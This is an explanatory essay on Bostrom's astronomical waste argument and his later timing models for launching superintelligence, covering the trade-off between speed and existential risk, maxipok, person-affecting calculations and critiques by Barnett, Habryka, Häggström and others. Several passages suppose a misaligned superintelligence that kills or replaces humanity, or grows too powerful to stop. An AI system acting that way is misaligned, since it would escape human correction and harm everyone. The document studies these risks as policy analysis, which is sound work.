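Someone can accept all of this and still not know whether speed should come first. A city that loses a million liters of water a day has an emergency if its reservoir holds ten million liters. If the reservoir holds a trillion, the leak would take more than 2,700 years to empty it, and the city would do better to spend its money on keeping the dam from bursting.

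Bostrom's 2003 paper counts the lives lost each second but gives no total for the lives at stake. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives. The closest was in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which estimated that people could create at least 10³⁵ lives over the whole future, or at least 10⁵⁸ with digital people. These totals cover far more than one supercluster, so dividing them by the 2003 paper's losses per second would understate how much a second's delay matters.

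A fairer comparison uses the same stars for both the loss and the total. If the supercluster remains usable for a billion years and supports the same number of people throughout, a year's delay loses one billionth of the total lives. This share is the c/V of the earlier inequality, and it is the same for all three of Bostrom's estimates. If each star supported a thousand times more people, both the loss from a year's delay and the total would be a thousand times larger.

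The number of lives lost per second of delay matters when comparing speed with a project that helps a fixed number of people, such as a hospital. It doesn't help in choosing between speed and a project that changes the chance of having that future at all, such as preventing extinction, because the value of both options grows with the number of lives per star.

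## Safety before speed: why a small change in the odds outweighs a long delay

After setting out the case for haste, Bostrom rejected it. In the third part of *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible has to consider whether people will ever settle space, as well as when. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today can speed up or slow down technology only by years or perhaps decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny part of the future, compared with nearly all of it in an existential catastrophe. So reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

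Bostrom did not show how he reached this figure, but a short calculation reproduces it.

### The exchange rate

Suppose that the stars remain usable for T years from now, that a civilization living among them produces the same amount of good every year, and that failure produces none. If settlement starts after d years and has a probability p of succeeding, its expected value is proportional to

p(T − d).

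Starting at once is then worth pT. Waiting d years and thereby raising the probability by D is worth (p + D)(T − d). The two are equal when

d = T × D/(p + D).

Let T be a billion years, let p be 0.80, and let the delay raise it by 0.01. Then

d = 1,000,000,000 × 0.01/0.81 ≈ 12.3 million years.

Counting lives leads to the same result. By Bostrom's biological estimate, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, or about 10³⁰ over a billion years if each lives for a century. Raising the chance of successful settlement by one percentage point therefore adds about 10²⁸ expected lives. A delay of 12.3 million years loses about 1.2 × 10²⁸ lives if settlement succeeds, so at an 81 percent chance of success the expected loss is also about 10²⁸.

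Since p + D cannot exceed 1, d is always at least T × D, which is 10 million years for a gain of one percentage point and a billion-year future. It equals that minimum only when the gain makes success certain. For someone who thinks humanity has a 10 percent chance, raising it to 11 percent is worth a delay of 91 million years, because it increases the expected value of the future by a tenth. Pessimists therefore have reason to accept a longer delay for the same gain.

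The formula also works in reverse. The gain that makes up for a delay of d years is

D = p × d/(T − d),

which gives these values when p is 0.80 and T is a billion years:

| Delay | Gain in probability that makes up for it |
|---|---|
| One day | 2 in a trillion |
| One year | 8 in 10 billion |
| Ten years | 8 in a billion |
| A century | 8 in 100 million |
| A million years | 8 in 10,000 |
| 100 million years | 9 in 100 |

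A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the odds by as little as one in a billion. The research project imagined at the start brings the technology a year sooner but adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. If p is 0.9, it would have to bring settlement forward by about 1.1 million years to justify that risk.

### What the calculation assumes

This argument works only if the future is long. If it lasted only a thousand years, the same percentage point would be worth about 12 years of delay.

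The value produced each year also has to stay roughly level, because a late start with a fixed end removes the last years of the civilization's life. If those years are far better than the earlier ones, the loss is larger. If settlers spread outward at a steady speed for the whole billion years, the number of stars they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the percentage point is worth a delay of about 3 million years instead of 12 million. If value instead grew by 1 percent a year until the end, the point would be worth a delay of only about 15 months. But growth at that rate multiplies value by about 20,000 in a thousand years, and a limited supply of matter and energy could not sustain it for long.

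The fixed end date is an assumption that strengthens the case for speed. If a later start also meant a later end, delay would lose nothing in this model, and any gain in safety would justify it.

The calculation also leaves out the danger of the waiting period, which Ćirković had pointed out, so D has to be the gain that remains after subtracting it. Even a small background hazard greatly changes the result. If each year of waiting carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of existential catastrophe, about 124 years of waiting would cancel the whole percentage point. At one in a million a year, it would take about 12,400 years. The figure of 12 million years includes only the loss from settling late and assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. A civilization facing hazards like these would lose more than it gained by waiting that long.

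Finally, the argument holds only if failure is worth close to nothing. Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, disputes this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist and could settle space themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and considers it a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical one.

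Barnett describes Bostrom's argument as concerning risks that would eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is wider, since it includes the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. One example in his 2002 paper is a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator. Such a machine would survive humanity, and it might spread to other stars without creating anything of value there. Barnett and Bostrom therefore disagree more about how good a civilization of AIs would be than about what counts as a catastrophe.

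By the formula, if the AI civilization were half as valuable as the human one it replaced, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 5.5 million years. If it were 99 percent as valuable, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 100,000 years. A ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one percentage point would stop being worthwhile only if the AI civilization's expected value fell short of the human one's by less than about one part in a million, or if the AIs were likely to do better than people.

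Barnett thinks nobody knows whether humans or AIs would do better. In an earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, he argued that preferring the human future without evidence is a bias toward one's own species. A reader replied that equal value is also a very strong claim, and that Barnett had given no evidence for it. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, so the right response is to suspend judgment. But anyone deciding on a delay must still act on some estimate, and the reason to wait disappears only if that estimate is very close to equality or favors the AIs.

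### "Priority number one, two, three and four"

Bostrom concluded from the exchange rate that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. He thought they could replace the instruction to maximize expected utility with the simpler "Minimize existential risk!" and should put all their efforts into that.

His reason was that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. This is slightly too strong, because an action that improves the odds by one in a trillion does not make up for a year's delay. That would take a gain about 800 times larger. But this threshold matters little in practice, because nobody can estimate a policy's effect on human survival to within one part in a billion.

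A funder can use the exchange rate to compare two ways of spending the same money. If a grant to engineers would bring settlement forward by an hour, a safety grant of the same size does more good if it raises the probability of success by more than about one in ten trillion. The funder still needs some reason to think that the safety grant improves the odds at all, even though the threshold seems easy to meet. The grant might pay for a report that nobody reads, or for research that makes a dangerous technology easier to build.

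Some risks are beyond anyone's control. Bostrom mentioned the possibility that a physical change in the vacuum of space began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and is now spreading toward Earth, destroying everything in its path. If all the remaining risks were of this kind, a utilitarian could improve only the date of settlement, so speed would become the first priority.

Reducing existential risk remains the top priority only while another year of work or another million dollars can still reduce it. Astronomers, for example, can reduce the risk from asteroids by mapping their orbits, but once they have found every dangerous one, another telescope would barely reduce the risk further.

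Barnett's main objection is that slowing AI probably wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction by much or change the very distant future predictably. In his 2026 essay, he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. By the formula, a one-point cut is more than a million times what would justify a ten-year delay. He rejects the longer delay because he weighs the risk against the people who would die during those ten years, and gives little weight to forecasts about the next billion years.

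Putting safety first can still favor speed. If two research programs are equally safe, the faster one is better, and by Bostrom's count each second it saves is worth trillions of lives. Speed can also improve safety. Bostrom argued in 2002 that "getting superintelligence early is desirable" because it would reduce other risks. A superintelligence could advise on policy and help people develop defenses against dangerous nanotechnology soon after the weapons became possible. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless people wanted to create superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

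The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste argues that most existential risk comes from new technologies, so anything that speeds them up also changes the risk. That change can be good or bad, and it will usually matter far more than the benefit of settling space sooner. Faster progress on vaccines probably makes humanity safer, while faster progress on engineered viruses makes it less safe. By Bostrom's argument, a utilitarian should judge both almost entirely by how they change the risk, rather than by how much time they save.

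Bostrom addressed this advice to people who want to maximize total wellbeing. Later in the paper, he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must balance safety against the risk that those people die of old age first.

### From a priority to a rule of thumb

Bostrom stated this priority as a rule in a 2002 paper, before he published the argument about delay. He called the rule *Maxipok*, short for maximizing the probability of an okay outcome, which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. He hoped it would keep them from putting their efforts into "feel-good projects" that leave the worst dangers untouched.

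Bostrom distinguished maxipok, which calls for making the end of the world less likely, from *maximin*, an older rule for choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can rule out the end of the world, so the worst result of every action includes it. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever would be best if the end were about to come, and Bostrom joked that this meant everyone should start partying.

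He returned to the rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, 2013), recommending it for anyone acting out of an impersonal concern for humanity. He also gave a new estimate of what is at stake that does not depend on settling space. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ more lives are possible. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point then saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

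The rule leaves out dates, which is a reasonable simplification of the exchange rate when the future is very long, because the term for delay is then close to zero. But it also leaves out differences among the outcomes that avoid disaster, and these can be large. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and would lower the value of civilization by 5 percent at all later times.

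With the government, the future has 95 percent of its full value for certain. Without it, the expected value is 99 percent. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it lowers the risk. But in a future of a billion years, a permanent loss of 5 percent is as bad as a delay of 50 million years, while the one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth only 10 million years. A small permanent change in quality matters even when the future is long enough to make delay unimportant, because the change lasts as long as the future does.

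The rule is safe if every likely future is either nearly worthless or close to the best possible, so that 95 percent outcomes rarely arise. Forethought quotes Bostrom as saying that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. To support such a division, he added that many civilizations that start out good enough might approach the ideal over time.

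Forethought finds this unconvincing. A dictator who ruled forever could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide space among themselves and use their shares well or badly, so the total value could fall almost anywhere between the extremes. The paper lists postponing AI as a possible remedy, because people could use the time to think before making irreversible decisions. This reason for delay does not depend on reducing the risk of catastrophe.

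### The argument without the delay

Later writers have often kept Bostrom's conclusion and left out the comparison that led to it. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, set out what he called the "standard version" of the astronomical waste argument in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence can be expected to be astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great too.
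3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is to maximize humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions can reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
5. If steps 3 and 4 hold, the best action depends mainly on its effect on existential risk.
6. So the best action is mainly a matter of reducing existential risk.

Delay does not appear in any of these steps. Beckstead then amended the last three to cover other lasting changes in humanity's course, but he did not put delay back.

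Other summaries of Bostrom's 2003 paper also omit or understate its case for speed. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), cite it for its emphasis on avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought quotes the line about priorities one to four without mentioning that Bostrom was ranking safety above speed. Barnett does describe a choice between the two, but in his 2026 summary the benefit of speed is at most billions of lives saved by better technology, against the more than 10²³ lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom estimated, on biological assumptions, that starting colonization a year earlier would add about 10²¹ lives, which is a far stronger case for speed, and he still concluded that safety should come first.

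The shorter argument compares existential risk with ordinary ways of doing good, such as curing disease, so it depends on there being an enormous number of future people. Someone who doubts that anyone will settle the stars, or that computers can be conscious, therefore has reason to doubt its conclusion. These doubts don't affect the comparison with delay, which depends on the length of the future and would hold even if humanity stayed on Earth for a billion years.

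Ignoring delay also makes it easier to assume that the argument favors slowing technology down. According to Barnett, people who want to delay AI commonly start from Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed, then add that a delay would give researchers and regulators time to make AI safer. Bostrom's 2003 paper supports only the first step. It calculates how much added safety would justify a delay, but doesn't estimate how much a delay in AI would improve safety.

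Bostrom repeats the comparison in a footnote to his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He summarizes the 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk. He had planned to include a full analysis of timing from that point of view. When he posted the 2026 paper on LessWrong, he explained that he had left this analysis for future work to keep the text from growing even longer, and that it "might never get done".

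## Speed for the sake of people now alive

The exchange rate of 12 million years depends on counting people who do not exist yet. In the fourth part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do instead.

### Old age against extinction

Bostrom first supposed that nobody alive at the time would live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of those six billion people. He considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would see existential risk as one very important cause among several, and would have to work out where they could do the most good.

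The case for speed is stronger if some people now alive might live to benefit. A singularity might happen in their lifetimes, or doctors might learn to halt and reverse aging. Bostrom thought even a skeptic should give this at least a 1 percent chance, because technology forecasts have such a poor record that nobody can confidently rule it out. Even a small chance matters because the benefit could be so large. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion subjective years is worth ten million years in expectation.

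This assumes that extra years keep their value however many a person already has. Extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot, and Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why these should lose their value so quickly.

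A person now alive therefore benefits only if civilization survives and the person lives until the technology arrives. The chance of benefiting is the product of these two probabilities, so a gain in safety can lower that chance if it takes too long. Bostrom did not say how much delay a given gain in safety would justify on this view, but his later figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.8 percent of the world's people each year, allows a rough estimate. Raising the chance of a safe outcome from 80 to 81 percent increases the product by 1.25 percent, which offsets the deaths from a delay of about a year and a half, whereas a total utilitarian would accept a delay of 12 million years for the same gain.

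Bostrom made the case against delay again in 2005, in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a story in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. A dragon, which stands for aging, demands ten thousand people every evening, and the kingdom has come to accept this as part of life. Its officials work on delivering the victims efficiently, while its sages explain why being eaten is natural. When engineers finally build a missile that kills the dragon, people celebrate but regret that it could have been done years earlier. Bostrom's moral is that it matters whether a cure for aging arrives in 24 years or 25, because more people would die in that extra year than live in Canada.

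The fable covers only the harm done by delay, since the missile carries no risk of killing everyone in the kingdom. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but the person-affecting perspective still favors speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book.

### Now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quantifies this balance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because old age and disease will kill everybody now alive.

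He therefore compares AI development to heart surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, where a person who refuses to play is safe. The heart patient can expect to live only several more months without surgery, but many more years, in better health, if it succeeds. Whether to operate today depends partly on how fast the disease is progressing and on whether a more skillful surgeon will soon be available.

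The simplest of his models allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, so the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

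(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. But even if a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest worthwhile risk would still be large, at 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Here x is the chance of human extinction. Bostrom notes that a *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might not kill everybody. The tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than 97 percent, and he thinks it could plausibly reach 100 percent on these assumptions.

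### How long to wait

Few people who want to slow AI down want to wait forever. Bostrom's second model lets safety research continue until the launch, and looks for the date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. It uses these quantities:

- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research reduces that risk (in the earlier inequality, r was the risk added by hurrying). If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). Progress of 10 percent a year gives r = 0.105, and after t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt).
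- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- t* is the best number of years to wait.

The expected years of life from a launch after t years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

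t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any delay loses more than it gains, so the best time to launch is now.

Suppose that safety improves by 10 percent a year. Then (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is 5.37, and the wait depends only on the initial risk:

- At 5 percent, the bracket is 0.05 × 5.37 = 0.27, so the best choice is to launch at once.
- At 20 percent, it is 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.
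- At 50 percent, it is 2.68, with a logarithm of 0.987, which gives 9.4 years.

The table of waiting times that Bostrom posted on LessWrong has the same three answers, but its entry for an initial risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year is wrong. The table gives 14.3 years, the same as the entry for 80 percent beside it, while the formula gives about 31.

Under the formula, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, because after that point another year's deaths take away more expected life than another year's research adds. If the risk starts at 50 percent, this takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die in that time, but waiting still raises the average person's expected remaining life, as measured at the start, from 700 years to about 910. Repeating the calculation a year later,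 with the risk a tenth lower, gives the same launch date.

An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if safety improves by 1 percent a year, because waiting achieves little. The best wait is 9.4 years at 10 percent, but it falls to 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent because the work is done sooner.

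The model overstates the loss of life from short delays. At a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as die in a year now. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths are decades away, and a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years.

With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the formula's launch threshold falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. A world with an initial risk of 20 percent should then wait nearly eleven years instead of eight months. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. The rate could also include deaths from wars and pandemics, but these would have to kill well over a hundred million people a year on average to justify Bostrom's figure.

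### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety improves by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
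| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors caution at first because the benefits of a launch are mostly centuries away. At 3 percent a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year life about 18. The longer life that a launch could bring is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If safety research made no progress, a launch with a 50 percent risk would never be worthwhile at this discount rate.

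A better life after the launch strengthens the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. However good that life might be, waiting makes sense if it makes people more likely to reach it. With a discount rate of 3 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above 34 percent.

Impatience can also favor hurrying when the quality of life would improve, since an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner. If life would become twice as good and the initial risk is 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the optimal delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

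Risk aversion matters because few people would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by setting the value of a life to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling that length then makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, so the flip is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60 percent. This lengthens most of the waits slightly.

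Bostrom also considers *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The old and the sick may die before a safer launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from a failed one. Giving their interests extra weight therefore makes the best launch date earlier, though Bostrom does not calculate how much earlier.

The argument depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which about 70 years make a complete life and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best waiting times would be significantly longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health.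 More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, someone could launch a superintelligence today, and safety research always moves at the same pace. Bostrom's next model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody has a system capable of superintelligence, so researchers have to work with weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its builders hold it back from general use. They can test the system itself and use its abilities in their research, so he expects safety research to advance quickly at first and then slow down.

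In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the first phase lasts five years and reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. In the second phase, once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent for a year, 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. An initial risk of 50 percent falls to about 30 percent by the time the system is ready, 21 percent after the next 3.6 months, and 15 percent a year later. The best time to launch is at that point, 1.3 years into the second phase. For an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months. Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results have one of these two lengths because they end exactly when he assumed progress would slow.

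Bostrom finds that people should often shorten the first phase too, if they can. With an initial risk of 20 percent in the same scenario, the best plan is to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is about 10 percent instead of 8, but the launch comes four years sooner. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it.

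This result assumes that the burst would be just as large no matter how little preparation came before it. If the five skipped years would have taught researchers what to test for, hurrying would also make the pause less useful. Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea and did not measure them.

A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. In his model of safety testing, the risk at the start of the second phase has one of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average of the seven possible risks is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimated risk to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent.

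The best plan is then a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, at a slightly higher risk. Testing always helps in the model, but only because the people in charge act on the results.

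Bostrom says that these models do not by themselves support any particular policy, in part because a badly designed pause could backfire.

### What people now alive care about

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that the models, even when they adjust years of life for quality, leave out much of what ordinary people want. In his view, people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand.

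Bostrom replied that the paper does consider love for children and grandchildren. He said this love is a reason to wait, since the young have time to, but people also love their parents and grandparents, who do not. He thought AI might help people understand the world better, since they already don't understand how most technology works. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

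Existing people wish for humanity to continue, so leaving that wish out of a paper about their interests is hard to justify. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. He was confident that practically any elected politician would call this a catastrophe, yet it counts as no loss in Bostrom's models, because everyone alive keeps all their years. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on extremely slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

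Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend much less on climate change and nuclear waste than on amenities for people now alive, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka agreed that people do not care equally about present and possible future people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

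Even a modest concern for later generations favors a longer delay. One LessWrong reader modified the timing model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch would then come after 19.5 years instead of 9.4, and its risk would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

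Habryka also complained that Bostrom often drops the "if" from his conclusions. For example, the paper states that surgery is the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds on a person-affecting view. Bostrom defended working out what follows from a view he does not fully accept. He thought the view might be part of a more plausible position, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence over a decision.

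Other readers welcomed the paper. One wanted to go further than Bostrom and argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including the readers of LessWrong and their parents, by delaying medical progress. The reader said that weighing 10²³ possible people against those now alive makes the living count for almost nothing, and that no moral view that does this deserves to be taken seriously. This position is close to Matthew Barnett's. The reader admitted that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low.

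Another commenter denied that slowing research harms anyone in the ordinary sense, arguing that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not injured the patients who would have received it. The first reader replied that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. They disagree about who is to blame, which doesn't affect the number of deaths in Bostrom's models.

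### Who takes the gamble

Another objection came from a footnote in which Bostrom says the chance of doom could stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader therefore imagined a superintelligence that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the baseline of 40, so the go/no-go model favors this outcome. Most people would find it horrific. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations would prefer it to a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

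Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk was acceptable. The first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and leaves out fairness and risk aversion, which he addresses later in the paper. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. Such killing would also leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives, while extinction would affect everyone equally.

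The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with a smaller number. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is also weaker than it sounds, because someone has to decide to launch a superintelligence. A company that deploys one at a known 20 percent risk exposes everyone on Earth to that risk, including people who would have refused it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström took up this lack of consent. He thought it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not everyone's, since that would amount to a ban. He found it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström also doubted that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cited no survey, and people's answers might depend on their age and health.

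Häggström was angrier about Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work. Bostrom can say that he is only following a person-affecting view to its conclusions, but Häggström held him responsible for publishing this analysis first, when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the one covering future generations is finished. Häggström feared that policymakers would treat the results as advice.

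Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery analogy, in which a planner seemed to decide on the operation without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the consequences of a launch regardless of who should decide on it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may go ahead when the calculation favors a launch and most people object.

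### Worse outcomes and other cures

Bostrom's models treat death as the worst that can happen. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it thought getting alignment almost right could be worse. If powerful people aligned a superintelligence with themselves alone, they could keep everyone else in servitude with no hope of escape. Another reader doubted this, because the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do every job better than people. But cousin_it thought the powerful would still want to dominate others.

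Such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest acceptable risk in the go/no-go model would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent.

The models also attribute nearly all gains in lifespan to superintelligence. The commenter quetzal_rainbow argued that *cryonics*, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, is a similar gamble that endangers nobody else. Bostrom replied that present methods have a somewhat decent chance of already preserving people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them. He was more hopeful that drugs that slow aging would be widely used, and agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

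In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now with a risk of 80 percent, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If other medical advances had already cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 18 years, or nearly 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3. He also thinks it might make sense for people to wait 50 years for a superintelligence if they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, since most of them could still expect to be alive.

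One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusions more than many of the things he models in detail. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress against aging had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that waiting also exposes people to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If people could somehow become safe from both kinds of danger, he thought a person-affecting view would favor "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

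## Changing the direction of progress instead of its pace

Waiting longer for superintelligence would be less dangerous if people were safe from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the date. A country that learns to detect new viruses before anyone can design them is safer than one that gets both abilities ten years sooner but in the opposite order.

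### Defenses before weapons

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, largely because he doubted that bans would work. If a technology could be very profitable and needs no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfect ban can be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few illegal factories do limited harm, but a single release of a weapon that copies itself in the wild could kill everyone.

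Governments have more influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted faster progress on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower progress on biological weapons. He thought an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally would leave security unchanged, unless it happened in "countries we identify as responsible" and extended their lead over possible enemies. This exception is risky because most governments consider themselves responsible, and each could use it to justify a race.

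Bostrom also considered a case in which several laboratories were about to build nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and nobody had a defense. He thought a coalition of countries should restrict the technology until a defense was ready, and should use force if a country refused to join and persuasion failed. Slowing a dangerous technology may therefore require far more than redirecting research funding.

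Scientists often object that cutting their funding is futile, since someone else will do the same research. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarked that they hardly ever say this about an increase in funding, although the argument applies equally well. He was willing to grant what he called the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, provided science and technology don't stop. Even then, timing matters, because a vaccine does much less good if it arrives a year after the plague. It also matters who has a capability first and what else exists by that time.

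### Which dangerous technology should come first

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence. A superintelligence would do research more efficiently than humans can, so progress would become explosive in every field, including defense. He therefore favored developing it before other dangerous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. But its designers would choose its original motivations, and afterwards it might be too powerful to stop, so he considered it crucial to make those motivations friendly to people.

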